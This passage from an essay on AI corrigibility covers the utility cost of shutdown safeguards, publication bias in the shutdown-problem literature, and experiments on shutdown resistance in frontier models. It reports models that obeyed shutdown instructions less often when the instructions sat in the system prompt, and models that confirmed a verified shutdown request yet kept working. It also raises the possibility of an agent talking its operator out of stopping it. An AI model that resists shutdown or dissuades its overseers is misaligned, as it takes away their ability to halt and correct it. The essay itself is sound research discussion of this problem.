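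One drawback of a shutdown design is the excess utility the agent gives up to stay stoppable. Suppose a safeguard loses x points of normal utility if nobody presses the button and prevents a loss of L points if somebody does. If the chance of a press is 1%, the safeguard is worthwhile when 0.01L > 0.99x, or x < L/99. An agent that always gives shutdown a weight of 25% installs the safeguard whenever x < L/3, so it may give up to 33 times as much utility as is worthwhile.

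If theorists proved that every agent indifferent to its shutdown button must overspend by at least some fixed amount, the conflict would look deep, and people could decide whether to accept the overspending. If they instead found a series of designs whose overspending shrinks towards zero, the conflict would look like a flaw in the early models. The same question applies to Thorstad's safety tax, which could also have a minimum above zero or be reducible towards zero.

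The number of published failures can also mislead. A counterexample is short, surprising and easy to publish, while a modest repair may look unoriginal. The commenter who compared the problem to a walk across London first published the idea as a separate post, then removed it after learning that it closely resembled Armstrong's work. They wondered why the book's resources imply that the switching problem is still open. People who read only those resources would learn about the failures but not the partial success.

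This bias probably hasn't hidden a complete solution, because anyone who found one would have strong reason to announce it. It is more likely to make a field that has made some progress look stuck. An unknown number of failures also went unpublished, and these would strengthen MIRI's case. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* mentions a number of clever ideas but describes only a few. Readers would need a register of proposals, including partial successes and abandoned attempts, to know how many attempts to include in the calculation.

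### Predictions and trained models

Lakatos also proposed judging research programmes by how they develop over time. A progressive programme predicts new facts that observers then find, while supporters of a degenerating one keep adjusting it to explain facts it didn't predict. A commenter under Raemon's post makes a similar charge against MIRI's supporters. According to the commenter, they say they predicted it when a model resists control, but when somebody finds a simpler explanation, they reply that their theory is about superintelligence and that present models are too weak to test it.

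An employee of Palisade Research, which tested whether models resist shutdown, replied that the simpler explanation doesn't account for some of the results. Another commenter thought that a few artificial experiments are weak evidence either way. The charge would be much weaker if MIRI's supporters said in advance which behaviour, at which level of ability, would count against a deep obstruction.

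Experiments on trained models can answer only part of the question. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials in which, surprisingly, models obeyed an instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda ended the resistance by clarifying the instructions. They also studied the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that it was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. In *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues inserted shutdown requests into recordings of software work and let seven models verify each request by checking a signature. In 63,000 tests on three sets of tasks, the models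 failed to comply between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, depending on the set. The worst rate for any model on any set was 11.7%, compared with 47.5% without the signature check. Some models confirmed the signature but kept working, explaining that they had unfinished work. These experiments can show whether current models stop when told to, and how much that depends on clear instructions. They can't show whether corrigibility and competence conflict in every capable agent, because nobody knows whether these models meet the conditions of the theorems, and the models were pursuing goals that the experimenters had given them. Biyani and colleagues also tested only what happens after a request arrives, so their tests would not detect an agent that talked its operator out of making one.
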